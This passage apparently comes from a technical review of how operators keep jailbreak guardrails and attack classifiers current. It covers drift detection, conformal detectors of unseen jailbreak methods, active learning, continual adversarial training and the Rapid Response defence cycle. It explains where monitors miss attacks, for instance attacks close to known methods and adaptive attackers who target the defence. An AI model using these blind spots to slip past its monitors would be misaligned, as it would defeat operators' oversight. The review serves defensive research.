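The simplest sign of a new attack or a change in the data is falling confidence. The operator averages the model's highest class probability over recent inputs and investigates if the average drops. This misses rare attacks and those the model classifies as benign with high confidence. For example, if a guardrail received about a million inputs a day, including 100 jailbreaks, and its confidence on those jailbreaks fell from 99% to 50% when they switched to a new type, the daily average would fall by only 0.005 percentage points. Entropy minimisation can also hide the drop because it raises the model's confidence.

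Another sign that an input is worth labelling is its distance from the training data. The operator measures how far the input's features are from the nearest known class, relative to how spread out that class is. This can reveal an unfamiliar input even when the classifier is confident. But harmless inputs can also be unfamiliar, and some attacks are close to a known class. For example, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a network to group apps by malware family, with benign apps as one more group. When a new malware family appeared, the network placed about half of that family's apps in or near the benign group.

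The operator can also test a stream of scores to combine weak evidence from many inputs. This helps if the new inputs arrive close together, but not if they make up 0.01% of the traffic. Piet and colleagues' active monitor can catch jailbreaks that look ordinary, but only after the jailbreaks have succeeded.

### Conformal p-values

A raw distance is hard to interpret, because one class may be much more spread out than another. A conformal p-value puts distances on a common scale by comparing them with those of n stored calibration examples from a known source:

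p = (1 + number of calibration examples at least as far away as the new input) / (n + 1)

Suppose the operator has 99 calibration prompts from one known jailbreak method, and four of them are at least as far from that method's average as a new prompt. The new prompt's p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.05. If it came from the same method, the chance of a p-value this low would be at most 5%, whatever the shape of the distribution. This guarantee assumes the new prompt and the calibration prompts are interchangeable draws. An attacker can violate that assumption by choosing a prompt that looks typical.

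The operator can also use the p-value to estimate how many false alarms to expect. If staff reviewed every prompt whose p-value against benign traffic was 0.001 or less, they would review up to about 1,000 benign prompts a day. Reducing this to 50 requires a cutoff of 0.00005. With n calibration prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the operator would need at least 19,999 of them.

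### Detecting unseen jailbreak methods

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector, Persist-3, that uses conformal p-values to test whether a stream of attacks comes from any known method.

1. A language model reads each prompt. The detector reduces the model's internal state to at most 32 numbers and computes a p-value against each known attack method.
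2. It converts each p-value to −log p, which is large for unusual prompts and averages about 1 for prompts from the method in question.
3. For each known method, it averages these values over the last ten prompts.
4. It takes the lowest of these averages, which measures the evidence against the best-fitting known method. If this stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, it raises an alarm.

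Because the detector uses the lowest average, a steady stream from any known method shouldn't raise an alarm, but a switch between two known methods still can. Suppose prompts score 1 against their own method and 4 against the other, and the threshold is 2. When the last ten prompts include five from each method, both averages are 2.5. The lower average is 2.2 with a six-to-four split and 1.9 with a seven-to-three split. It therefore exceeds 2 for exactly three prompts in a row, and the detector raises a false alarm. The old method no longer affects the result twelve prompts after the switch.

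The test used 11 attack methods and four open language models, holding out one attack method at a time. Each stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the held-out method halfway. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of these switches, and a second detector, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that stayed with one known method, and each raised alarms on fewer than 1% of switches between known methods.

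The more a held-out attack method differed from its nearest known one, the more often it was detected, with a correlation of 0.98 across the 11 methods. Missing an attack that resembles a known one may do no harm if the guardrail already blocks it, but these detectors would probably also miss a slightly changed attack that gets past the guardrail.

Qian and colleagues also replayed stored attacks through two existing guardrails, sending every prompt after an alarm to stricter review. The share of successful attacks that one guardrail blocked rose from 39.7% to 47.1% with Persist-3 and to 49.7% with the cumulative detector. For the other guardrail, the share rose from 30.4% to 37.4% and 40.0%, respectively. They used only one language model and assumed that stricter review always prevents the harmful answer.

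The biggest limitation is that the streams contain only attacks. A typical benign prompt may also be far from every known attack method, so the test can't run on raw traffic. The operator would have to separate out the attacks first, and any that the guardrail missed would never reach the detector.

### Choosing among doubtful inputs

Active learning methods choose which inputs to label, mostly using one or more of three criteria. Uncertainty sampling picks the inputs the model is least sure about. Diversity sampling groups similar inputs and picks a few from each group. Other methods estimate how much labelling an input would change the model.

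Suppose the guardrail has put 100 prompts on a shortlist, and staff have time for six.

| Prompts on the shortlist | Number | Guardrail's score |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical versions of a harmless quiz | 60 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| Harmless questions about medicines | 15 | about 0.40 |
| Versions of a new jailbreak | 25 | about 0.30 |

Uncertainty sampling uses all six labels on the quiz, even though the first label shows that it is harmless. With 60 labels, it would still use them all on the quiz. Diversity sampling, with two labels for each of three groups, finds the jailbreak and leaves labels for the other two kinds of prompt.

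For a classifier that retrains only its last layer, the expected effect of a label can be calculated from the prompt's feature vector f and attack probability p. The gradient of the log loss with respect to the layer's weights is (p − y)f, where y is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. Averaging the gradient's length over the two possible labels, weighted by the model's own probabilities, gives a score of 2p(1 − p)‖f‖. If all the prompts have feature vectors of the same length, the quiz comes first again, with a score of 0.5‖f‖ against 0.42‖f‖ for the jailbreak. If the jailbreak's feature vector is 1.5 times as long, its score rises to 0.63 on the same scale, and all six labels go to versions of the jailbreak. The rule still picks duplicates because it scores each prompt separately.

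Retraining after every label would solve much of this problem, since one quiz label would probably make the model more confident about the other versions. But staff normally receive prompts in batches and return the labels later. A system can instead shortlist prompts by uncertainty or expected effect and then choose a diverse set from the shortlist. Grouping the whole day's traffic would be less useful. If a million prompts are split into 50 groups, the average group has 20,000 prompts, and 25 jailbreaks could easily go unnoticed in one of them.

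If the guardrail gave the jailbreak a score of 0.02, selecting prompts by uncertainty or expected effect would not put it on the shortlist. The operator would have to reserve some labels for prompts that a distance measure marks as unusual, and even this might miss a jailbreak that looks like an ordinary question.

### Active test-time adaptation

*Active Test-Time Adaptation* (Gui, Li and Ji, 2024) combines active learning with test-time adaptation. The model receives unlabelled batches, and a limited number of inputs can be labelled as they arrive. The paper's method, SimATTA, treats inputs differently depending on how confident the model's predictions are.

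1. The original model, whose weights stay fixed, assigns pseudo-labels to inputs with low entropy. These stand in for the original training data, which is unavailable.
2. The method groups high-entropy inputs together with previously labelled ones. Each labelled input counts for as many inputs as it represents.
3. If a group contains no labelled input, the method requests a label for the input nearest its centre.
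4. The model trains on both the human labels and the pseudo-labels.

The third step avoids labelling many near-duplicates. However, Gui and colleagues warn that the first step can reinforce mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence, and suggest that it might be worth using some of the labels to correct some of them.

They also derived how much weight to give a few new labels. Let λ be the share of training examples that come from the old data, and w the weight that training gives them. Their bound on the excess error for new data has the form

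wA + B√(w²/λ + (1 − w)²/(1 − λ))

where A grows with the difference between old and new data, and B falls as the total number of examples grows. With λ = 0.99, A = 0.2 and B = 0.03, equal weight per example (w = 0.99) gives a bound of 0.228. Setting w to 0.9, so that the new 1% of examples gets 10% of the weight, lowers it slightly to 0.220. Giving the new labels half the weight raises it to 0.251, because the model then depends too much on a small, noisy sample.

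In the main test, a network trained on photographs classified artworks, cartoons and sketches from PACS. With up to 300 labels, roughly 4% of the stream, its accuracy as the images arrived was 76.9% on artworks, 70.9% on cartoons and 75.4% on sketches. Tent reached 67.3%, 64.6% and 44.7%, respectively.

The choice of images to label mattered less. The next table shows accuracy after adaptation with a budget of 300 labels. All methods except SimATTA could search the whole collection before selecting images. CLUE groups inputs and gives uncertain ones more weight.

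| Selection method | Artworks | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.2% | 80.8% | 84.3% |
| Highest entropy | 88.0% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Diversity only | 79.3% | 79.6% | 83.9% |
| CLUE | 84.0% | 84.8% | 86.9% |
| SimATTA | 84.7% | 83.1% | 83.8% |

Labelling randomly chosen inputs gave an average of 82.1%, compared with 83.9% for SimATTA and 85.2% for CLUE. Random selection works well here because there are only seven classes and all of them are common. For the guardrail, where attacks are rare, a good selection rule should matter far more.

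### When to ask, and what to ask

SimATTA collects a small buffer of inputs before choosing which to label. *TAPS* (2025) points out that privacy rules or limited storage may prevent this. Its method for vision-language models receives one input at a time and decides immediately whether to request a label, using a threshold that adjusts as the stream continues.

Labels can also be more useful at some times than at others. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) requests one label from only a fraction r of batches. It counts the confident predictions in each batch and requests a label if the count is high compared with recent batches. To keep the overall fraction close to r, it adjusts the fraction of batches it selects to r + (rt − u)/H, where t is the number of batches so far, u is the number of labels used and H sets how fast it corrects. With r = 0.5 and H = 100, a model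 that has used 40 labels after 100 batches would select the top 60% of batches by this count instead of the top 50%.

Within a chosen batch, the method selects the input on which the model's prediction differs most from that of a slowly averaged copy of the model. A large difference suggests that the model is still changing how it handles such inputs. On ImageNet-K, a shifted version of ImageNet, the method had an error rate of 57.2% with at most one label per two batches, compared with 58.0% for the best earlier method, which used one label per batch.

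It is unclear whether the timing rule suits security. The rule favours periods when the model is confident, so it may delay label requests when a new attack has made the model unsure. Also, one label per two batches of 64 is 156 times the guardrail's labelling rate. Attacks are so rare in the guardrail's traffic that the number of confident predictions would give almost no information about them.

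In *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback*, Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2025) reduced the work per label by asking people only whether the model's prediction was right. They cite an experiment in which people took 11.7 seconds to choose among 50 classes and were wrong 12.7% of the time. A yes-or-no comparison took them 1.6 seconds, and they were wrong 0.8% of the time.

One method runs the network several times with random parts switched off, averages the results and requests feedback on whether the predictions with the lowest average probability are right. The update then raises the probability of right predictions and lowers that of wrong ones. The model also trains on unlabelled inputs where its normal prediction matches the averaged one. Its accuracy was on average 13.3 points higher than that of the methods it was compared with, and it beat SimATTA even though SimATTA received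 full labels.

This saving mostly disappears with two classes. If staff say that "benign" is wrong, the operator knows the prompt is an attack, so their answer is already a full label. Asking which kind of attack it is takes longer but can add useful information, as work on malware shows.

### Android malware, 2012 to 2021

Android malware is a good test of these ideas because researchers have years of dated apps. Chen and colleagues used about 320,000 apps from 2012 to 2018 and another 100,000 from 2019 to 2021. About 10% of the apps in each set were malware. The F1 of a classifier trained on one year of data fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months. On the longer dataset, a classifier that was never updated missed 38% of malware on average.

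In their experiments, the system selects apps for labelling each month, updates the classifier and then classifies the next month's apps. An analyst records whether each selected app is malware and, if so, which family it belongs to. The classifier first converts each app into features using contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar examples close together. With a fixed distance m, the training loss pushes the features towards three conditions:

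- Two apps from the same malware family should be as close as possible.
- Two benign apps, or two malicious apps from different families, should be within m of each other.
- A benign app and a malicious app should be at least 2m apart.

The second condition makes the network learn what malware has in common across families. In one example, a network trained this way placed a new family among the other malware, whereas ordinary contrastive training had placed about half of that family near benign apps.

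To choose apps for labelling, the system treats its own prediction for a new app as the true label and computes the training loss between that app and its nearest labelled neighbours. This "pseudo-loss" increases when neighbours with the predicted label are farther away than a margin m, or when neighbours with the other label are closer than 2m. Suppose m is 0.5 and the classifier predicts that an app is benign. Two benign neighbours at distances of 0.4 and 0.6 contribute an average of 0.05, because only the second exceeds m, by 0.1. A malicious neighbour at 0.45 contributes 0.55, because it is 0.55 closer than 2m. The total is 0.60, which makes the app a good candidate for labelling. If the malicious neighbour were 1.2 away, it would contribute nothing and the total would be only 0.05. The full score also includes the classifier's ordinary uncertainty.

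The table gives the share of malware missed, averaged over the test months. The comparison method is a linear classifier with uncertainty sampling, which was usually the best of the earlier methods. False positive rates were below 1% throughout.

| Labels per month | 2013–2018, linear | 2013–2018, contrastive | 2020–2021, linear | 2020–2021, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
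| 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

The newer dataset was much harder for both methods. The contrastive system missed less malware on it with 50 labels a month than any previously published method did with 400, but giving the system 200 labels a month instead of 50 made no difference.

Better features and better selection both helped. On the older data with 200 labels, selecting inputs by pseudo-loss instead of uncertainty sampling reduced the share of malware that the contrastive classifier missed from 11.9% to 9.4%. On the newer data, most of the improvement seems to come from the features, because a different selection rule using the same contrastive features missed 28.5%, close to the full system's 27.7%.

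A ransomware family called Mecor shows how selection can fail. In June 2014, both classifiers missed every Mecor sample, and these made up 47% of the malware they missed. Uncertainty sampling never selected a Mecor sample for labelling, and the linear classifier's F1 stayed low for the rest of the year. The pseudo-loss selected some in June, and the contrastive classifier's F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.94 the next month.

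Continuing training from the existing weights also helped. With 200 labels a month, a plain neural network with uncertainty sampling missed 15.9% of malware when it continued training and 19.7% when it started from scratch each month. The researchers suggest that new examples have the largest losses at first, so they have a disproportionate influence on continued training despite being few.

These results are probably optimistic. Fifty labels covered about 1% of a month's apps, 200 times the share labelled for the guardrail, and malware was a thousand times as common among the apps as jailbreaks were in the guardrail's traffic. The newer dataset also included only malware that more than 15 antivirus engines had flagged and benign apps that none had flagged, which excludes the ambiguous cases that analysts would struggle with most.

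### Late and wrong labels

Chen and colleagues simulated their analysts with later results from VirusTotal, assuming that its verdicts eventually become correct. The classifier therefore received labels in June 2014 that may not have been settled until much later. If the Mecor labels had arrived a month later, the recovery in July couldn't have depended on them.

Near-duplicates also waste more labels when labels arrive late. If the harmless quiz appears throughout the day and labels take a day to come back, uncertainty sampling can use all 50 labels on it before the first one returns. The operator can prevent this by treating prompts under review as already labelled and skipping new prompts that are very similar to them. SimATTA's groups could help with this, because a selected input can represent its neighbours before its label arrives.

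A delayed label may also correct an error that an earlier update has already fixed. Before training on the label, the operator can run the current model on the prompt again. If the model classifies the prompt correctly with high confidence, training on it will change the model little, though it is still useful as a test example.

Wrong labels are particularly harmful when attacks are rare. Suppose staff label 50 random prompts a day and mistake 1% of benign prompts for attacks. Over 200 days they produce about 100 false "attack" labels and find one real attack. If they instead label prompts that the guardrail has flagged, 8% of which are attacks, about one in ten "attack" labels is wrong at the same error rate.

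A second reader can remove most of the false attack labels by checking only the prompts labelled as attacks. In the random sample, this adds about one reading every two days. If the second reader also has a 1% error rate and makes mistakes independently of the first, about one false attack label remains after 200 days instead of 100. Having three people read every prompt would cut the number of prompts staff can label from 50 a day to about 16.

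Two readers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Active learning tends to select borderline prompts, which are often hard for people too, and two readers who misunderstand the policy in the same way will agree on the wrong label.

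## How can a model learn new attacks without forgetting old ones?

Training a guardrail solely on ten examples of a new jailbreak can cause catastrophic forgetting, even when a single set of weights could handle both the old and new attacks.

### Forgetting in a linear classifier

For example, a linear classifier with two features might flag an input if the weighted sum of its features, the score, is positive. The operator has trained it to catch attack A, with features (1, −1), and to let through a benign input with features (−1, −1). The weights (1, 0) classify both correctly, giving A a score of 1 and the benign input a score of −1. Attack B then appears, with features (−1, 2). Its score is −1, so the classifier misses it.

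The operator now trains on B alone, with a target score of 1. Each gradient descent step on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1, adds 0.1 × (1 − B's score) × (−1, 2) to the weights.

| Steps on B | Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Score of benign input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.3 |
| 3 | (0.65, 0.7) | −0.05 | 0.75 | −1.35 |
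| Many | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 | 1 | −1.4 |

After three steps the classifier misses A. Each step moves the weights in the direction of B's features, which changes A's score by a multiple of A·B. Here A·B is −3, so learning B lowers A's score. Checking for false alarms would not reveal the problem, because the benign input's score falls too. Yet the weights (3, 2) would classify all three inputs correctly, with a score of 1 for both A and B and −5 for the benign input.

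### Replay

The most direct remedy is to store old examples and mix them into later training, which is called replay. If the operator trains on A and B together, the weights eventually reach (3, 2).

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) measures how much replay helps an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The researchers first trained the classifier to resist small changes spread over the whole image, then fine-tuned it on three attacks in turn, which shift pixels slightly out of place, change every pixel by a limited amount, and alter the colours. They generated the test attacks against the same model they were evaluating, and counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack introduced so far. The penalty in the last two rows limits how far an attack can move the model's outputs.

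| Fine-tuning | After 2 attacks | After 3 | After 4 | Hours of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 41.1% | 8.0% | 2.5% | 7.5 |
| Replay, one attack per batch | 48.1% | 29.0% | 29.4% | 7.0 |
| Replay, worst attack for each image | 51.3% | 35.2% | 36.0% | 18.1 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 55.0% | 36.7% | 19.2% | 10.7 |
| Replay, one attack per batch, with penalty | 55.8% | 35.7% | 34.9% | 9.7 |

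Without replay or the penalty, accuracy against the pixel-shifting attack fell from 54.5% to 11.2% after one further round of fine-tuning, and to 3.9% after two. Replaying one attack per batch prevented most of this loss and took no longer than training on the newest attack alone. Retraining from scratch on all four attacks reached 37.4% accuracy but took 61 hours. On CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet, retraining from scratch was more accurate than fine-tuning.

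Dai and colleagues had the program behind each attack, so they could run it on the full training set to produce fresh examples of old attacks. An operator with ten captured jailbreaks can only repeat those ten, and the classifier may memorise them. The choice of examples to replay also matters. *COPA* (2026), a defence against instructions hidden in text that a language model reads, balances its stored examples across attack types and repeats the ones it currently handles badly more often.

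Replay also retrains the model on any bad examples that got into the store. In image experiments from *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026), the replay method iCaRL did better than a weight-penalty method when poisoning was infrequent, but significantly worse than such methods when it was frequent.

### Penalties on important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old examples once it has measured how much each weight matters to the old task. It then penalises changes to the important weights while the model learns the new task:

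L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, wᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures its importance. To estimate it, developers take the derivative of the log probability of the correct label with respect to that weight, square it, and average the result over the old data.

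In the linear example with squared error, Fᵢ is the average square of feature i, which is 1 for both weights. Training on B then gives the weights (1, 0) + 2/(5 + λ) × (−1, 2). With λ = 3, the weights are (0.75, 0.5), and A and B both score 0.25. The classifier forgets A if λ is below 1 and never learns B if λ is above 5. The operator has to choose λ before knowing what the next attack will look like.

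EWC finds a weaker solution than replay because it penalises changes to each weight separately. Raising both weights by 2 would keep A's score at 1 and raise B's from −1 to 1, but EWC penalises this change heavily. A penalty that accounted for combined changes would need a number for every pair of weights, which is impractical for a large network.

Dai and colleagues' penalty is the largest distance ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ for each image, averaged over images and added to the loss. Here h gives the model's outputs, x is an ordinary image and x′ is an altered version that the attack can produce. They proved that the gap in loss between two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of these average distances for both attacks, plus a term for sampling error. Keeping the outputs stable can therefore protect against an old attack without examples of it. The penalty worked well for three attacks, but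 accuracy fell by almost half at the fourth when the researchers trained only on the newest attack. They also used the penalty in the original training, which then took twice as long.

### Separate parameters

The operator can also keep the old weights fixed and add new ones for each new attack. In the linear example, a second classifier with weights (0, 1) gives B a score of 2 and gives both A and the benign input a score of −1. If the system flags any input that either classifier scores above zero, it catches both attacks, and learning B can't change A's score from the first classifier.

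However, false alarms add up. If the guardrail had ten such classifiers and each wrongly flagged a different 0.1% of benign prompts, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. A system can avoid this by using only one set of weights for each input, but then it has to choose the right set.

Wang, Wang and Qian (2025) tried this with image attacks in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*. Their method, DDeR, starts with a frozen CLIP model and a set of low-rank corrections that all attacks share. Each attack gets its own router, a single layer that sets the weight of each correction. Another network selects the router that suits an incoming image. To train that network without old images, DDeR stores the mean and spread of each attack's features and draws artificial features from them.

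After training on five attacks in sequence, DDeR correctly classified 67% to 70% of attacked ImageNet images and 70.3% of ordinary ones. SSEAT, a replay method, correctly classified 57% to 59% of attacked images and 61.0% of ordinary ones. DDeR's memory use during training peaked at 19.4 gigabytes, compared with 32.5 for SSEAT. Most of the improvement over a single shared router came from choosing a router for each image. The artificial features added another two to five percentage points of accuracy on attacked images.

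It's unclear whether the test attacks targeted the finished defence. DDeR's accuracy was 68.6% under FGSM, which changes an image in a single step, and 68.5% under AutoAttack, a much stronger set of attacks. If both had targeted the finished defence, AutoAttack would normally have lowered accuracy more.

### Memory and privacy

The table shows these remedies for a guardrail with 3 billion parameters and 2,560 features, assuming 2 kilobytes per prompt and 2 bytes per stored number.

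| Remedy | What the operator stores | Memory | User data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | A year of labelled prompts (18,250) | 37 MB | Full text |
| EWC | Old weights and one importance value per weight | 12 GB | None directly |
| Separate parameters | One low-rank correction per attack | 8 MB per attack | None directly |
| Stored averages | One list of features per class and attack | 5 KB each | Averaged features |

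Replay takes few resources for text, so its main drawback for the guardrail is privacy. Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, point out that privacy rules and legal restrictions may make old attack data unavailable. Wang, Wang and Qian raise the same concern, but neither paper measures how much private information a stored set would expose. The alternatives are not completely private either, because a model's weights can memorise training examples and an average computed from one prompt is just that prompt's features.

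### Continual Adversarial Defense

Few-shot class-incremental learning addresses this problem when labels are scarce. The model first learns some classes from plenty of data. New classes then arrive in stages with K labelled examples each, and the model has to recognise all the classes so far, usually without the old data. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) applied this approach to attacks. The method, CAD, leaves the original image classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the defence model, to classify attacked images.

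1. The defence model trains on a full dataset of images altered by a first attack. The researchers used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in the direction that increases the classifier's loss.
2. CAD freezes the feature extractor, which is everything except the last layer.
3. When a new attack appears, people supply K labelled examples for each class. CAD discards those that the defence model already classifies correctly.
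4. The last layer gets a new output for every class. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, "dog" is class 5. A dog altered by the second new attack becomes class 5 + 10 × 2 = 25.
5. CAD trains the new outputs on the few examples, then stores the average features of each class under the new attack.
6. To classify an image, CAD divides the number of the winning output by 10 and keeps the remainder. Output 25 gives 5, so the answer is "dog".

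Giving each attack its own set of outputs lets the model represent the same class differently under each attack. Dog images altered by the first attack may be far in feature space from those altered by the second, and a single "dog" output would have to cover both.

The frozen extractor can't make room for new attacks later, so CAD reserves space during the first stage. It adds unused outputs for all the attacks it expects. It also creates artificial examples by mixing the internal features of images from two different classes. Let x be a real image of class y, and let z be a mixture. Let v be the reserved output that fits best, let k be the known class that fits z best, and let CE be cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The loss is then

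L₀ = CE(f(x), y) + γ·CE(f(x) without y, v) + CE(f(z), v) + γ·CE(f(z) without v, k)

The first term trains ordinary classification. The third trains the model to assign mixtures to reserved outputs, which forces each real class into a smaller region and leaves gaps between the classes. The two terms with γ, which is set to 0.01, train the model's second-best answer to be a reserved output for a real image and a known class for a mixture. Wang, Ling and colleagues write that the second term pushes real images away from the reserved outputs, but minimising it as printed pushes them towards those outputs.

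In later stages, the stored averages take the place of old images:

L = CE(f(x), y) + 0.5·CE(g(p), c)

Here p is a stored average, c is its class-and-attack label, and g is the last layer. This is replay with one example per class and attack. It works because the extractor is frozen; otherwise, the stored features would no longer match those it produces for the same images. For 100 classes and nine attacks, the averages take about 3.7 megabytes, while the 8,000 images from the later stages would take about 1.2 gigabytes uncompressed.

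Finally, a small four-layer network takes each image and outputs two weights, w₁ and w₂. The system's output is w₁·(original model's outputs) + w₂·(defence model's outputs). Ideally, the weights favour the original model for ordinary images and the defence model for altered ones. The small network learns during the first stage from images with artificial disturbances, so it needs no examples of later attacks.

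### Results of the tests

The first test used ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, with ten examples per class, or 1,000 images for each new attack. CAD's accuracy was between 81.9% and 83.7% across nine attacks, and 88.1% on ordinary images. The undefended classifier scored 89.8% on ordinary images and almost zero under attack. The best competing method, which tries to remove disturbances before classification, scored 75% to 78% under attack and 74.0% on ordinary images. These figures seem to give accuracy on each attack at the stage when CAD learned it, so they show how well CAD adapts but not how much it later forgets.

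The second test measured forgetting on CIFAR-10 by averaging accuracy over all attacks so far. The attacks were more varied, and some changed only a few pixels. FACT and OrCo with ADBS are other methods for few-shot class-incremental learning.

| Method | 1 attack | 3 attacks | 6 attacks | 9 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 95.5% | 67.0% | 23.7% | 22.2% |
| FACT | 94.5% | 86.4% | 78.6% | 74.6% |
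| OrCo with ADBS | 94.6% | 86.6% | 80.3% | 75.3% |
| CAD | 94.5% | 90.5% | 81.1% | 78.2% |

CAD beats EWC by a wide margin, but EWC wasn't designed to learn from 100 images at a time. The few-shot methods OrCo and ADBS are fairer comparisons, and CAD leads them by about three points after nine attacks. Much of CAD's advantage over EWC may therefore come from few-shot methods in general.

Wang, Ling and colleagues also tested a version of CAD with plenty of data and a separate defence model for each attack. After nine attacks on CIFAR-10, it averaged 95.2% accuracy, 17 points above the few-shot version. On ImageNet-100, the average difference was less than one point. Ten examples per class seem to be enough when the new attack resembles the first, but much less adequate when it doesn't.

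In a shorter sequence of four varied attacks, CAD's final average accuracy was 85.3%. It fell to 71.8% without the reserved space and to 78.5% without the stored averages. Removing the small weighing network left accuracy under attack unchanged but reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 95.8% to 55.9%. CAD therefore depends heavily on this network to tell which images are ordinary.

The researchers also tested whether CAD would stop needing updates once it had learned enough attacks. They trained it on a series of simulated attacks and tested it on four real ones that it hadn't trained on. Average accuracy on those four rose from 71.9% at the start to 80.2% after ten simulated attacks, 86.1% after 20 and 88.7% after 30, then stayed about the same through 40. But all four test attacks belong to the same family as PGD and change every pixel by a limited amount, so the plateau is little evidence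 about attacks that change a few pixels drastically or move pixels around. Reaching the plateau also took at least three times as many stages as the main tests had.

### Attackers who don't know about the defence

The attackers in CAD's tests know the original classifier's architecture and have its training data, but don't know that a defence exists. The researchers computed each attack against the original classifier and then gave the altered images to the full system. An adaptive attacker, who knew about CAD, could instead search for images that fool the defence model, or that make the weighing network send them to the undefended classifier. The reported accuracies are therefore upper bounds on CAD's accuracy against such an attacker.

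The attacks in the ImageNet-100 test are also closely related. Most repeat PGD's basic step with changes such as momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, or random resizing of the image. In the CIFAR-10 experiment on unfamiliar attacks, a defence model trained only on PGD correctly classified about 72% of images from four of these related attacks. After the model learned four more attacks of the same kind, this rose only to 77%.

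The comparison with adversarial training is uneven too. Those methods train the classifier itself to be robust, so there is no separate undefended model to attack. Wang, Ling and colleagues therefore tested them with black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the model's internals. The competing models also weren't updated during the tests, while CAD received 1,000 labelled images of each new attack. The results support the claim that CAD learns known attacks from few examples, but not that it is more robust than adversarial training. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Wang, Wang and Qian include CAD in their main comparisons, so most of the evidence for it comes from its developers.

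### Lifelong defence against attackers who know the model

Zhou and Hua studied sequences of attacks in which the attacker can use the defended model's own gradients. Their method, AIR, stores no old data, only a copy of the previous model. It makes substitutes for old examples from the new attack's images in two ways. One adds random noise and then rotates, crops, flips or partly erases the image. The other blends two images, giving each between 30% and 70% of the weight. The new model learns the new attack while matching the previous model's outputs on these substitutes:

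L = L_attack + λ₁(L_noise + L_blend) + λ₂L_consistency

L_attack is the adversarial training loss on the new attack. L_noise and L_blend measure how far the new model's outputs differ from the old model's on each kind of substitute. L_consistency trains the new model to give similar outputs for an attacked image and its noisy version. Both attacks start from the same photographs, so noisy versions of newly attacked images may be close enough to the old attack for the old model's outputs to be useful.

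The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy after training on PGD, then on the weaker FGSM, and finally on ordinary images. This order causes more forgetting than the reverse. Joint training uses all three kinds of image at once.

| Method | PGD | FGSM | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 21.9% | 36.8% | 84.6% |
| EWC | 27.3% | 51.7% | 75.2% |
| Frozen features | 44.4% | 53.6% | 73.8% |
| AIR | 42.4% | 52.4% | 76.7% |
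| Joint training | 44.4% | 51.4% | 70.6% |

AIR comes close to joint training on PGD and does slightly better than it on the other two attacks. Its accuracy under attack is far below CAD's, but the attacks on CAD didn't target the defence, so the numbers aren't comparable. EWC looks much better here than in CAD's tests, probably because here it trained on full datasets. On MNIST, after training on PGD and then FGSM, EWC kept 94.8% accuracy against PGD, compared with 2.6% when training only on new data.

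*SHIELD* (2025), however, criticises AIR for testing only two or three tasks in a row, so AIR's performance on longer sequences is uncertain. Zhou and Hua also used full training sets and assumed that the defender knows at test time which attack it is facing, but a guardrail's operator has neither full training sets nor that knowledge.

Freezing the features did slightly better than AIR on both attacks in this order, but much worse when training started with ordinary images and ended with PGD, where accuracy on ordinary images was 38.0%, compared with 75.8% for AIR. Features learned from a strong attack seem to transfer to weaker ones, but features learned from ordinary images don't transfer well to attacks. CAD also freezes an extractor trained on PGD, so it might do considerably worse if its first attack were weak.

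## How do language-model guardrails respond to new jailbreaks?

A guardrail's operator who has captured only a few jailbreaks can use a language model to turn each one into hundreds of training examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence built on this idea in *Rapid Response*. The operator watches for jailbreaks that succeed and blocks each kind soon after it appears, rather than trying to resist every jailbreak from the start.

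### The response cycle

One round of this defence has five steps.

1. Somebody notices a jailbreak that got past the guardrail. It may come from a user's report, a paid outside tester or an automatic monitor such as the one Piet and colleagues built.
2. A language model writes many variants, which keep the jailbreak's approach but ask for different harmful things.
3. The operator retrains the guardrail on the captured jailbreak, the variants and a set of benign prompts.
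4. The operator recalibrates the threshold above which the guardrail blocks a prompt.
5. The operator tests the new version on stored prompts and releases it.

If a captured jailbreak asks for help with fraud, a guardrail trained on it alone may learn to block the topic of fraud and miss the same approach when somebody uses it to ask about weapons. Training on a thousand variants of the jailbreak about different topics teaches the guardrail to recognise the approach, because that is all the variants have in common.

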